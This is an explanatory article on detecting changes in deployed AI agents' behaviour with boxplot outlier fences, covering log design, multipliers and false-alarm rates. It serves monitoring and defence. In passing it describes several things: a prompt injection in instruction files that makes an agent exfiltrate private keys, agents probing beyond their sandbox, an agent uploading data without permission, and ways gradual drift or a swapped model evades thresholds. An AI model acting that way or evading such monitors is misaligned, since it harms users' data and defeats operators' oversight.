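# Monitoring deployed AI agents with boxplot outlier rules: sudden jumps and gradual change

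## The boxplot rule and its use on an agent's action log

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as run code, query a database, send messages or change files, often with nobody approving each step. A company that deploys an agent needs to notice when the agent's behaviour changes. One simple way is to count something the agent does each day, such as the customer records it reads, and flag any day whose count is far from the agent's own past counts. The boxplot rule, which the American statistician John Tukey developed in the 1970s, defines "far". It needs no examples of past failures and takes only a few lines of code. It works well for days that stand out sharply but poorly for slow change, especially when the operator keeps recomputing the limits from recent days, because the limits then rise with the counts.

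### Agents, action logs and units

Definitions of "agent" vary by field. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) included a product in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* only if it could work with little human oversight, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, act on its surroundings through tools, and handle loosely specified tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls made without help and for write access to a computer. The tool calls matter most for monitoring because each one leaves a record that a program can count.

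The action log is the time-stamped record of those calls and their effects. A typical entry holds the time, the tool, the agent's request, the result and how long the call took. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors on such records, along with the agent's text and a measure of how uncertain the model was about each word. Removing the uncertainty measure made no difference to the main monitor's accuracy on the four datasets that had it, which is useful to operators who rent a model and can't see inside it. A log can still have gaps, and counts taken from it will then be too low. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fragmented logging across distributed systems among the obstacles that practitioners described.

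To apply a rule to the log, the operator chooses a quantity, a period and a unit. The unit is either one agent or one agent in one customer's account, in which case a support agent that serves two shops counts as two units. This gives each unit a series with one number per period, such as the number of records read each day.

Each unit's series needs a baseline, and research on card fraud offers two options. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, explain that an expected value can come from the account's own past behaviour or from similar accounts. Weston, Hand and colleagues (2017), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, use similar accounts. They find a group of accounts that behave alike, assume that the group will keep moving together, and flag an account that strays from it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research*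 (2010) reports that Bolton and Hand described both peer comparison and "break point analysis", which monitors a single account over time, in 2001.

If every shopper spends more in December, comparing each one with a peer group avoids flagging ordinary holiday spending. But agents often have no comparable peers because they do different jobs. Forty database lookups may be routine for an agent that reads customer records all day but alarming for one that repairs code.

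A monitor calibrated on one agent can fail on another, even when the two differ only modestly. Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running one language model and applied it to agents running another, with the task and tools matched. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random failing run above a random healthy one, was 0.527, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It also raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second group's own healthy runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885. Dubey's monitor is far more elaborate than a boxplot and works step by step within a run, so these figures don't carry over to daily counts, but they do make it hard to assume that one agent's normal range will fit another.

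An agent's own past behavior also varies. Customers bring different problems on different days, and, as Rao and colleagues point out, an agent that gets exactly the same task twice may handle it differently. The noise, written σ, is the standard deviation of this ordinary variation. A useful rule has to ignore ordinary variation and flag anything beyond it. Practitioners at the NIST workshops said the field still has to work out baselines and deviation thresholds for deployed AI systems.

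### Quartiles and fences

Tukey's way of drawing the line starts by sorting the past values from lowest to highest. The first quartile, Q1, cuts off the lowest quarter of them, and the third quartile, Q3, cuts off the highest quarter. The distance between the two is the interquartile range, or IQR, and it spans the middle half of the data. The fences stand some multiple of that distance outside the quartiles:

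lower fence = Q1 − k × IQR

upper fence = Q3 + k × IQR

The number k is the multiplier. Tukey called the fences at k = 1.5 the inner fences and those at k = 3 the outer fences. He labelled a value between the inner and outer fences "outside" and a value beyond the outer fences "far out" (Lin, Zhang and Tong, 2026, *When Tukey Meets Chauvenet*). The inner fences are used much more often, and "fence" alone means an inner fence from here on.

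*John W. Tukey and Data Analysis* (Hoaglin, 2003), a memoir by one of Tukey's collaborators, describes how the multipliers changed between editions of Tukey's book *Exploratory Data Analysis*. The preliminary edition, in 1970, used 1.0 and 1.5, and the first full edition, in 1977, used 1.5 and 3.0. Nobody derived 1.5 from a theorem, and Tukey's habit was to try a technique on many data sets and adjust it. Hoaglin, Boris Iglewicz and Tukey only later studied how the fences perform on normal and heavier-tailed data, in work published in 1986.

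Tukey meant the rule to pick out values for somebody to look at, and Hoaglin is explicit that Tukey wasn't offering a formal rule for declaring outliers. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page of its engineering statistics handbook, recommends finding out why a strange value appeared before deciding whether to remove it, since the value may hold information about the process or about how the data were recorded. Bolton and Hand likewise treat a suspicious score in fraud work as a reason to investigate, because statistics alone can seldom establish fraud. A flag on an agent's series is therefore a reason to open that day's log.

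Tukey also had in mind a batch of data, a set of values that an analyst already has and examines together. A monitor works on a stream, comparing each new day's value with fences computed from earlier days, so the small chance of flagging an ordinary day recurs every day the agent runs. A stream also has an order, which a batch lacks, and that order may be the only sign of a problem.

### A support agent that looks up customer records

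For example, a support agent's log might record how many customer records the agent looked up each day. Over twelve days the counts, sorted, are 34, 36, 37, 38, 39, 40, 40, 41, 42, 43, 45 and 47. The lower six have a median of 37.5 and the upper six a median of 42.5, so Q1 = 37.5, Q3 = 42.5 and the IQR is 5. The fences are 1.5 × 5 = 7.5 below Q1 and above Q3, at 30 and 50, and all twelve counts fall between them.

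Twelve days is a small sample of the agent's behaviour. Suppose its long-run behaviour follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation (σ) of 5, and the days are independent of one another. The quartiles then lie 0.674σ either side of the mean, which puts the long-run fences at 26.5 and 53.5. We will use these figures, all calculated from the assumptions above, as the standard example.

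| | Twelve recorded days | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 and Q3 | 37.5 and 42.5 | 36.6 and 43.4 |
| IQR | 5 | 6.7 |
| Inner fences (k = 1.5) | 30 and 50 | 26.5 and 53.5 |
| Outer fences (k = 3) | 22.5 and 57.5 | 16.4 and 63.6 |

The long-run fences lie 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, slightly tighter than the three-standard-deviation limits common in factory quality control. Lin and colleagues match those limits to a multiplier of about 1.72. The fences from the twelve days are tighter still, at two standard deviations, because those days happened to be calmer than usual. A monitor using the twelve-day fences would flag more ordinary days than one using the long-run fences.

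Different software can produce different fences from the same log, because there are several ways to compute a quartile from a handful of values. The example uses the medians of the two halves. NIST's handbook interpolates at positions based on one more than the number of values, which here gives quartiles of 37.25 and 42.75 and fences of 29 and 51. The default in NumPy, a widely used Python library, gives quartiles of 37.75 and 42.25 and fences of 31 and 49. NumPy's default would therefore flag a day with 50 lookups, while the other two methods would not. The differences shrink as the history grows, but an operator should pick one method and keep to it.

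A mistake in the history affects quartiles less than it affects the mean and standard deviation. If a logging fault had turned the 47 into 470, the quartiles wouldn't change, and the fences would stay at 30 and 50. But the mean would rise to about 75 and the standard deviation to about 124, so a limit of three standard deviations above the mean would be about 448. A later day with 200 lookups, five times the usual number, would be under that limit but far above the upper boxplot fence.

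### An unusual day, a jump and a drift

People who set up a monitor like this usually hope to catch any change in the agent, and there are at least three kinds of change.

Suppose the agent looks up 62 records on Tuesday and 41 on Wednesday. Tuesday was unusual, perhaps because a customer sent in a backlog of old complaints. The rule flags 62 under either pair of inner fences. This is the closest use to the one Tukey intended, which was to find values that don't look like the rest of a set.

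A jump is a sudden change that lasts. Suppose somebody edits the agent's instructions, and from the next morning it looks up about 55 records a day. If the first day's count is 55, it lies above the fence and raises the same kind of flag as Tuesday's. The operator needs the following days' counts to distinguish a jump from a single odd day. Whether the rule flags those days too depends on the baseline, the stretch of past values from which the operator computes the fences, and on whether the new, higher counts have entered it.

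If the average instead rises by half a record a day, after thirty days it has also gone from 40 to 55. This is drift, or gradual change. The daily rise is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Under the example's assumptions, the difference between two consecutive days varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7, so an extra half record is not noticeable from one day to the next.

The boxplot rule doesn't take the order of the counts into account. The example above listed the twelve counts in sorted order for convenience. If they had arrived in that order, from 34 on the first day to 47 on the twelfth, the agent's daily lookups would have grown by 38% in under two weeks. The quartiles would be the same, the fences would still be 30 and 50, and no count would fall outside them.

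A running total makes the three cases easier to see. Bolton and Hand mention that cumulative spending on an individual credit card tends to follow a remarkably straight line, and that a sudden jump or a sudden change in slope is worth investigating. On a running total of the support agent's lookups, the busy Tuesday would appear as a jump, the new instructions as a change in slope, and the drift as a slow bend, which is easy to miss by eye.

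Dubey found the same problem within single runs. When an agent drifts slowly, each step is still predictable from the last, so a statistic that uses only recent steps never crosses its threshold. Dubey therefore added up small excesses over time, which Tukey's rule doesn't do.

Drift is also hard to monitor because much of it is harmless. Bolton and Hand warn that legitimate account holders gradually change their habits, and that a fraud system should avoid raising false alarms when they do. One remedy they describe is to update the model of normal behaviour over time. That is sensible for an agent's operator if the agent's activity is changing only because the shop is gaining customers. But if the agent has begun to read records it doesn't need, the same update makes the monitor treat those reads as normal.

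### Rules of this kind on agents

Developers already apply the boxplot rule to agent logs, at least on a small scale. Katta's *One Hermes tool call took 4.8 seconds*, a post on the developer site DEV, describes one 47-step run of a research agent. The quartiles of the step times were 650 and 900 milliseconds, which put the fences at 275 and 1,275 milliseconds. Two tool calls were above the upper fence, at 1,890 and 4,800 milliseconds. Both went to an external search service that limits how often a client may call it, and the slower one was a retry after the service rejected a request. Katta regards the 1,890-millisecond call as mild, but by Tukey's labels it is also "far out" because it is above the outer fence of 1,650 milliseconds.

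This is very close to what Tukey had in mind, because the batch was finished and a person investigated its two odd values and found the cause. Katta also suggests restricting the calculation to tool calls, because quick events such as opening a session would otherwise pull the distribution down. The exercise doesn't test whether the rule can monitor an agent for months.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for verifying the identity of autonomous agents that is closer to continuous monitoring. Part of the scheme compares an agent's recent behaviour with its own baseline, in case somebody has secretly swapped the underlying model. It uses a mean and a standard deviation where Tukey would use quartiles. In a hypothetical example, a trading agent's response time has a historical mean of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15, so a limit of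 three standard deviations allows a deviation of 45 milliseconds. The platform then observes a response time of 280 milliseconds, which is 80 above the mean, and the agent's owner receives an alert.

Ramil and colleagues write that a deviation of 30 milliseconds would not have triggered this check. Boxplot fences would have missed it too, because on normal data with the same spread they would allow about 40 milliseconds. A swapped model goes undetected if it keeps every measured quantity within tolerance, and the paper's formal guarantee does not cover that case. Ramil and colleagues suggest measuring more quantities and setting each tolerance by a statistical rule. Two of the rules they name accumulate evidence over time.

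## Turning an action log into one series per agent

Before applying Tukey's rule, an operator has to convert the events in an action log into a list of numbers. This means deciding whose actions to count, which actions, over what period, and relative to how much work. A poor choice can hide a change that adjusting the rule's multiplier will not reveal.

### Choosing the unit and the actions

Each series should cover one job done under one set of instructions. If a support agent serves two shops, a sale at the larger one could hide a change in how the agent treats the smaller one's customers, so the operator keeps a separate series for each shop. An agent with two jobs causes a similar problem. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding anomalies in the logs of its customer-management software, warns that an account with two purposes, such as administration and everyday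 work, adds noise.

Pooling agents because they run the same language model is risky too. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed agents through fixed sequences of data-analysis tasks. Among the 106 agents scored for accuracy, when two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Some of that may be chance rather than a lasting difference between agents, but it's a reason to start with a separate series for each agent.

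The next step is to choose which actions to count. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on what auditors need from agent records, lists candidates including tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries and approvals. The total number of tool calls is the easiest to compute, but it's usually a poor choice. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' sessions on GitHub, contains about 28.5 million tool calls, or 45.6 for each session with a non-empty log. File operations such as viewing and editing make up 40% of these calls, shell commands 37%, and actions on GitHub itself, such as posting comments, only 3.8%. If an average session's GitHub actions doubled, its total would rise from 45.6 calls to about 47.3 (calculated), an increase that would be very hard to notice.

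A series is more useful when it counts something close to the harm the operator worries about. For the support agent, that could be customer records read, refunds issued or messages sent to outside addresses. A count of calls can't replace a count of records, because one call can return many records. Salesforce's guide prints a sample log for a fictional employee who is about to leave for another company. Eleven requests early in the morning returned 111 rows, and ten that afternoon returned 2,272 (both totals calculated from the log). A count of requests would not show this increase, although a separate check in the guide did flag the account for sending requests unusually fast.

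Some behaviours can't be identified from a tool's name alone, so the operator needs a rule for which log entries count. Jiang and Colditz wrote such rules for their other group, 200 agents with 18 tasks each. An agent showed "curiosity" if it opened a file in its task folder that the task didn't need, and it was "probing" if it went beyond the folder, for example by searching the rest of the system or trying something the environment blocked. Fixed rules scored every command, and a language model then rated every task independently. The two agreed on 98.9% of tasks for curiosity and 98.4% for probing. Agents probed on only 18% of tasks, so a rater who never reported probing would have matched the rules about 82% of the time. Kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.97 for curiosity and 0.95 for probing. A human reviewer who didn't see the rules' scores agreed with them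 on all 50 tasks in a random sample, although a sample that size is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6% (calculated, at 95% confidence).

These rules were fairly easy to write because the researchers had told every agent which files each task needed. A support desk can write similar rules by matching lookups to tickets, and treating a lookup as expected only if the record belongs to the customer who opened the ticket. The operator could then track the share of tickets with at least one unexpected lookup, much as Jiang and Colditz reported the share of tasks with probing. That share doesn't reflect the number of unexpected lookups per ticket, so a ticket on which the agent read 300 other customers' records counts the same as a ticket on which it read one.

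### Choosing the period and dividing by exposure

A day is a sensible default period. With hourly counts, forty lookups over an eight-hour day would average only five an hour, and rarer actions would produce long runs of zeros, which quartiles handle badly. Weekly totals are steadier, but there are only 52 a year, and a problem that starts on Monday doesn't show up until the week ends.

An agent will have more work in some periods than in others, whatever their length. Dividing each period's count by the agent's exposure turns the count into a rate. Exposure is the amount of work that gave the agent a chance to act, such as tickets handled, sessions opened or hours run. Suppose the support agent handled exactly 40 tickets on every day of its baseline and averaged 40 lookups a day, or one per ticket. The long-run fences for the daily count were 26.5 and 53.5. Dividing them by 40 gives fences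 for the rate of 0.66 and 1.34 lookups per ticket.

| Day | Lookups | Tickets | Lookups per ticket | Count flagged? | Rate flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 40 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Busy | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Changed behaviour | 80 | 40 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Changed behaviour, quiet day | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | No | Yes |

On the busy day the agent did its usual work on twice as many tickets, whereas 80 lookups on 40 tickets mean that it now reads two records per ticket instead of one. The raw count is the same on both days. It also looks normal on the quiet day, when the agent made 40 lookups on only 20 tickets. The sample script in Salesforce's guide totals each account's rows per day and calculates how many standard deviations each total is from the account's own average. It doesn't adjust for workload, so it could also flag a busy day like this one.

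Rates vary more on days with little work. If tickets are independent, the standard deviation of the rate is 0.125 on a day with 40 tickets and 0.25 on a day with ten. Assuming normal variation, fences that flag under 1% of unchanged 40-ticket days would flag roughly 18% of unchanged ten-ticket days (calculated). To reduce these false flags, an operator can merge quiet days or end each period after a fixed number of tickets instead of at midnight.

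Jiang and Colditz made a similar choice when they measured an agent's working life in completed tasks. Models differ in speed, so two agents may do very different amounts of work in the same time. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent program with several language models, and the median time per task was 103 seconds with the fastest model and 413 seconds with the slowest. However, fixed-size periods take longer to fill when an agent has less work, so any alarm comes later.

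Tickets opened by customers are a safer denominator than sessions because the agent doesn't normally control them. If the agent can open new sessions, it may spread the same job over more of them, and lookups per session will fall although nothing has improved. The operator should still keep the plain count as a second series, because somebody who floods the shop with fake tickets to extract customer data could raise lookups to 800 a day while the rate stays at one per ticket.

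### Missing days and new agents

A zero in the series should mean that the agent had work and didn't perform the action. If it had no tickets, the rate is undefined and the operator should leave the day blank. The operator should also leave the day blank if logging failed, but someone should find out why, since the agent may have been active during the gap.

Filling blanks with zeros can widen the fences so much that the rule misses unusual days. Suppose the twelve recorded days from the earlier example were weekdays, starting on a Monday, and the logging software wrote a zero for each of the four weekend days. The quartiles would move from 37.5 and 42.5 to 17 and 41.5, and the upper fence would rise from 50 to about 78 (calculated). The rule would no longer flag the Tuesday with 62 lookups. The lower fence would be about −20, so the rule couldn't flag a working day with no lookups.

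Salesforce's script groups events by account and date, so a day without events produces no total. This keeps false zeros out of the series, but it also means the script can't flag an agent that stops producing events. An operator who wants to detect this needs a separate check that the agent is running.

A new agent has no history to compute fences from, so the script handles accounts with fewer than a set minimum of baseline days separately. The number of days the boxplot rule needs should be decided together with the multiplier. A new agent may also behave differently later, so fences from its first days may be wrong for its second month, and more data from the same early weeks wouldn't solve this. The agents in Jiang and Colditz's study kept a notebook of earlier tasks, and they opened unnecessary files on 32% of the first six tasks but on 19% of the last twelve. Every agent did the tasks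 in the same order, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the fall.

### How Salesforce monitors its customers' agents

Salesforce's security team has done much of this for Agentforce, its platform for customers to build their own agents. In a March conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) said that the platform receives about 1.8 million prompts a day and that the team's monitor produces fewer than 30 alerts a day without reading any of the customers' prompts. A summary of the talk's transcript, published under the same title, adds that more than 12,000 agents are active each day and that the team covers 55,000 customer organisations.

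The team had too many custom agents to write down in advance what each should do, so it compares sessions with past behaviour. It keeps baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation, and combines the deviations from all three into one priority. This helps limit alerts, because a session that looks odd on one baseline may look ordinary on the others. Flagging 1% of agents every day would have given the team 120 flags a day to investigate. The scores are in standard deviations rather than multiples of the IQR, so a single extreme day can distort them more than it would a boxplot.

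The team dropped a score it had built for the complexity of database queries. It had expected somebody stealing data to write complicated queries, but on this platform the agents write them, so the score mostly reflected how customers had designed their agents. Simpler counts, such as how often somebody invoked an agent and how often the agent accessed sensitive data, worked better and took far less effort to build. Several of the team's measures are rates or shares of the kind described above, such as database calls per session and the proportion of all available data that the agent read.

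Another talk from the company took a more complex approach. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Huang (2026) presented a proof of concept that uses more than 30 features per agent and an algorithm that groups agents by similarity. An operator with one or two agents would have little to group, and the simple counts are easier to copy.

New agents trigger many alerts for about their first 14 days, and the team advises security staff to plan for this so that analysts don't lose trust in the monitor. The system works in batches and takes 12 to 24 hours to detect anything, which is similar to the delay of a daily boxplot rule.

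"Fewer than 30 alerts" describes how much work the monitor creates for investigators. Judging its accuracy would require knowing what share of the alerts were right and how many bad sessions never caused one. In March, the team was still building a way to score past alerts.

### What the log has to contain

The Salesforce team's first obstacle was that its engineering logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent was responsible, so the team could not tell a busy employee from a compromised agent. To fix this, the team had engineers log structured events that link the user, the agent and the action. A boxplot monitor similarly needs each entry to identify who invoked the agent, which agent acted and what it acted on. The operator needs the agent's identity to divide the log into one series per agent, and needs to know what the agent acted on to count records as well as calls.

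*Auditable Agents* gives the example of a database call that appears in the log without its query or the data it returned, and describes such an action as covered but not recoverable. That log entry is enough to build a series of calls per day. For a series of records per day, the log must also include the number of rows returned, but not their contents, so an operator can often build the series without storing customers' data twice.

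In *AgentLogs*, the agent is identified by the user account attached to the workflow run, not by the task. The name of the language model is missing for 25.3% of sessions. An operator with that gap may see lookups jump on a Thursday and have no way to check whether the model changed the night before.

Recommendations for agent logs usually call for much more than a count requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the purpose that a human approved, the permissions in force, each tool's inputs and outputs, and the chain of delegation at the time of the call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. When several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating layer responsible for consistent records. These fields are most useful after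 a flag, when somebody has to work out why the agent acted as it did.

More detail doesn't guarantee a better series, though. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared logging methods by where in the system they record, what they record and how. They concluded that detailed logs may still lack the evidence an analyst needs, and that records in the same format may not mean the same thing. Both conclusions apply to counting. For example, one logging tool might write a single entry for a lookup that needed three attempts, and another might write three entries. If the operator switches logging tools, the series can jump even though the agent hasn't changed.

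### The agent's own record and a record from outside

Wang and colleagues also divide logging methods by how they capture events. Some run inside the agent's software, and others intercept the agent's traffic at a boundary, such as the gateway to a tool or the operating system. Built-in logging has direct access to plans and model calls, but its smallest entry is usually one agent action, which can start a program that does much more.

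Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy to record what those programs do. It runs an agent inside an isolated virtual machine and records the network traffic and the system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system. In one run, the agent had to find made-up references in a bibliography. Its own log showed one action, which was running a few lines of code to look up seven titles. AgentSpy recorded that this code connected to Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times.

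The gap is more serious when somebody is trying to hide an action. In another example, an attacker adds a line to the agent's instruction files telling it to refresh a cache with a helper script. The script uploads the user's private keys to a stranger's server, then runs the checks the task required. The agent's record contains one successful command, so the daily count goes up by one. The system calls show a program opening the key file and connecting to the server.

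The outside record also shows how noisy an agent's counts can be. Bühler and colleagues ran the bibliography task three times with the same agent and model, and all three runs passed every test. The agent and its scripts executed 32 commands in the first run, 57 in the second and 109 in the third, and made 175, 175 and 261 connections to outside hosts (totals calculated from their counts). A coding agent that is free to choose its method can therefore triple its command count without anything going wrong. The Salesforce talk's summary describes agents as more predictable than human users, which may well be true of agents with a narrow job. In the bibliography runs, connections varied less than commands, but three runs are far too few to establish that connections make a steadier series.

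AgentSpy is a tool for test runs, and its evaluation covers 77 benchmark tasks rather than months of deployment. The tool didn't slow the agent significantly. It would also give an incomplete view of the support agent, because a connection to a remote database doesn't show how many customer records came back. The database's own access log would be a better outside source. The agent also can't normally edit that log, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST has called for logs that withstand tampering by the agents themselves.

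### What a count leaves out

Reducing even a perfect log to one number a day discards information, starting with the order of actions. An agent that checks a customer's identity and then opens the record makes the same two calls as one that opens the record first. AgentSpy's summaries also omit the order. The underlying log has a time for every event, but the summary of a run lists only the commands, files and hosts involved and how often the agent used each.

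A total also hides changes in the mix of lookups. Suppose the support agent used to look up 35 order histories and five sets of payment details a day, and now looks up five order histories and 35 sets of payment details. The total is still 40. A separate series for payment details would show the change at once, but each extra series adds false alarms, so an operator can't track everything separately. Bühler and colleagues compare runs by the share of activity that goes to each resource. This keeps the mix but loses the volume, so a run with ten connections to one site and two to another counts as identical to a run with 20 and four.

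The purpose of an action is even harder to recover. Bühler and colleagues recount a case that OpenAI disclosed in autumn 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without permission, only because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A daily count would include that upload as one more web request. Jiang and Colditz deliberately avoided inferring intent from their agents' commands, and an operator can't infer it from a count. If uploads to public sites are never acceptable, the operator can set an alert for the first one without needing a baseline.

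## Choosing the multiplier and the length of history

A boxplot monitor's false alarm rate depends mainly on the multiplier k and the number of past days used to compute the fences. All the rates below assume that the agent's daily counts are stable, independent and normally distributed, as in the standard example with a mean of 40 lookups and a standard deviation of 5, because both effects are easiest to work out in that case. Skewed or correlated counts can give very different rates.

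### What each multiplier does

With quartiles 0.6745σ either side of the mean, and therefore an IQR of 1.349σ, the distance from the mean to either fence at k = 1.5 is

0.6745σ + 1.5 × 1.349σ = 2.698σ

An ordinary value falls outside the fences with probability 2Φ(−2.698), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal value is below x. This probability is 0.7%, or about one in 143. A monitor that checks one daily count for one agent would therefore raise a false alarm about every five months.

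The table gives the same calculation for four multipliers. Its last column is the average wait for a flag after the agent's mean jumps from 40 to 55 lookups, counting the day of the flag.

| k | Distance from mean | Fences in the example | False-alarm rate | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.70σ | 26.5 and 53.5 | 0.70% | 143 days | 1.6 days |
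| 1.72 | 3.00σ | 25.0 and 55.0 | 0.27% | 1 year | 2.0 days |
| 2.2 | 3.64σ | 21.8 and 58.2 | 0.027% | 10 years | 3.8 days |
| 3 | 4.72σ | 16.4 and 63.6 | 0.0002% | about 1,200 years | 23 days |

Smaller jumps take much longer to detect. Torng, Liao and colleagues (2009) studied boxplot fences as a factory control chart. With fences at three standard deviations, the average wait was 2.0 values after a jump of three standard deviations, 6.3 after a jump of two and 43.9 after a jump of one. If the support agent's mean rose from 40 to 45 lookups, this monitor would typically take weeks to flag it.

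The right multiplier depends partly on what happens after a flag. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, argue that a rule for discarding data has to be formal and conservative, but that a much looser rule is enough if someone will look for the cause. By the same reasoning, k = 1.5 may suit a flag that prompts someone to spend five minutes reading the log, but it's a poor choice if the flag automatically suspends the agent.

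### Flagging days within the history

Before using a history as a baseline, an operator may want to check it for odd days by applying the rule to the history itself. Tukey originally used the rule this way, but the risk of at least one false flag is high. In simulations that Iglewicz and Hoaglin published with Tukey in 1986, between 14% and 33% of samples of 5 to 20 values drawn from a normal distribution had at least one value outside the fences at k = 1.5.

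Iglewicz and Hoaglin list the chance for other sample sizes and multipliers:

| Values in the sample | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.8% | 9.4% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 23.2% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 36.5% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 52.3% | 11.5% | 0.3% |

With 100 values and k = 1.5, the simulated chance of at least one false flag is about the 50% expected from 100 independent chances of 0.7% (calculated). With ten values, the same calculation gives only 7%, but the simulated figure is almost 20%. The difference arises because quartiles computed from ten values are unreliable and sometimes land too close together. At k = 3, unreliable quartiles are nearly the only source of false flags, so the chance of a false flag falls as the sample grows.

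In 1987, Hoaglin and Iglewicz recommended a multiplier of about 2.2 to keep the chance of any false flag near 5%, or about 2.0 to keep it near 10%. According to Lin and colleagues, 2.2 holds for samples of up to 300. In larger samples, the multiplier has to keep growing with sample size. In *Some Asymptotic Analysis of Resistant Rules For Outlier Labeling*, Angus (1989) derived how fast it must grow for the normal and several other distributions.

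Lin and colleagues use a different target. They set k so that a normal sample of any size contains half a false flag on average:

k = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.25/n) / 1.35 − 0.5

Here n is the number of values and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula gives 1.13 for 18 values, 1.5 for 72, 1.93 for 500 and 2.38 for 5,000. In a test on normal samples of 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 values, with two extreme values planted in each, Tukey's multiplier of 1.5 flagged 0, 1, 46 and 355 ordinary values. The new formula flagged 0, 0, 0 and 1. These counts come from a single sample of each size, but they're close to what the theory predicts.

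In small samples the formula makes the fences narrower than Tukey's, which can help detect outliers. When Lin and colleagues applied it to 18 years of pay rises for junior civil servants in Hong Kong, it flagged three years of frozen pay that Tukey's multiplier of 1.5 did not.

However, a monitor shouldn't use this formula to judge new days. For the twelve recorded days in the earlier example, it gives k = 1.01, with fences at about 32.5 and 47.5. None of the twelve days falls outside these fences, but by calculation about 13% of the agent's future ordinary days would, or nearly one a week. The formula allows narrow fences for a short history because few values are being tested. A monitor keeps testing new values indefinitely, so a short history is a reason to make its fences wider.

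### Judging a new day against past days

Control-chart users work in two phases, as Torng and colleagues describe. In the set-up phase, the operator collects values and computes the limits. In the monitoring phase, the operator compares new values with those limits. An extreme new value can't move its own fences if they were computed without it. The same precaution works for comparisons within a group. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes an experiment with 220 runs of an agent system in which some monitors scored each run against only the other runs.

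The 0.7% rate assumes that the operator knows the true quartiles. In practice, the operator estimates them from n past values, so a different set of days would have produced different fences. The operator can calculate the size of this error in three steps.

In a large normal sample, each quartile has a sampling variance of about 1.857σ²/n, and the two quartiles have a covariance of about 0.619σ²/n. Both figures come from the standard formula for sample quantiles, which depends on the distribution's density at each quartile.

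The upper fence at k = 1.5 is Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), which is the same as 2.5 × Q3 − 1.5 × Q1. Its variance is therefore

(2.5² + 1.5²) × 1.857σ²/n − 2 × 2.5 × 1.5 × 0.619σ²/n ≈ 11.1σ²/n

A new value has its own variance of σ² and is independent of the fence. The gap between them has a mean of 2.698σ and a variance of σ² × (1 + 11.1/n). Counting both fences, the false-alarm rate for a new value is about

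2Φ(−2.698 / √(1 + 11.1/n))

With 14 past values, the rate is 4.4%, more than six times the rate with known quartiles. The next table extends the calculation to other multipliers, which change the 11.1 to 13.4, 19.3 and 31.6.

| Past values | k = 1.5 | k = 1.72 | k = 2.2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 28 | 2.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.004% |
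| Unlimited | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |

These are large-sample approximations, and the row for 14 values is the least reliable. At that length, the false-alarm rate also depends on the quartile method. With k = 1.5, a rough correction for the method gives a rate of about 6% for NumPy's default and 3% for NIST's method.

Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, derived a formula of the same form for factory charts based on means and standard deviations. Users of those charts commonly set the limits from 30 samples of five items each. Quesenberry calculated that this raises the false-alarm rate from 0.27% to 0.38%.

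Quesenberry also showed that false alarms are not independent when the limits are estimated. Every new value is compared with the same limits, so if those are too tight, more false alarms are likely to follow the first. For example, the twelve-day fences of 30 and 50 flag 4.6% of ordinary days, or one in 22, for as long as the operator keeps them. Another operator, whose twelve days happened to vary unusually widely, might wait years for a false alarm.

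This makes the average run length misleading for a short history. In Quesenberry's simulations of charts for single measurements, limits set from 50 past values gave an average of 1,106 values before the first false alarm, compared with 370 for the true limits. A few charts with very wide limits raised the average, even though false alarms after short runs were more common than with the true limits. Quesenberry recommended at least 300 past values. That is ten months of daily counts, which few operators of a new agent will have.

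Boxplot fences need even more history than limits based on the mean and standard deviation. Fences at three standard deviations need about two and a half times as many past values to be equally steady (calculated). In return, a single logging fault can't distort the quartiles used to set them.

### Fewer false alarms or faster detection

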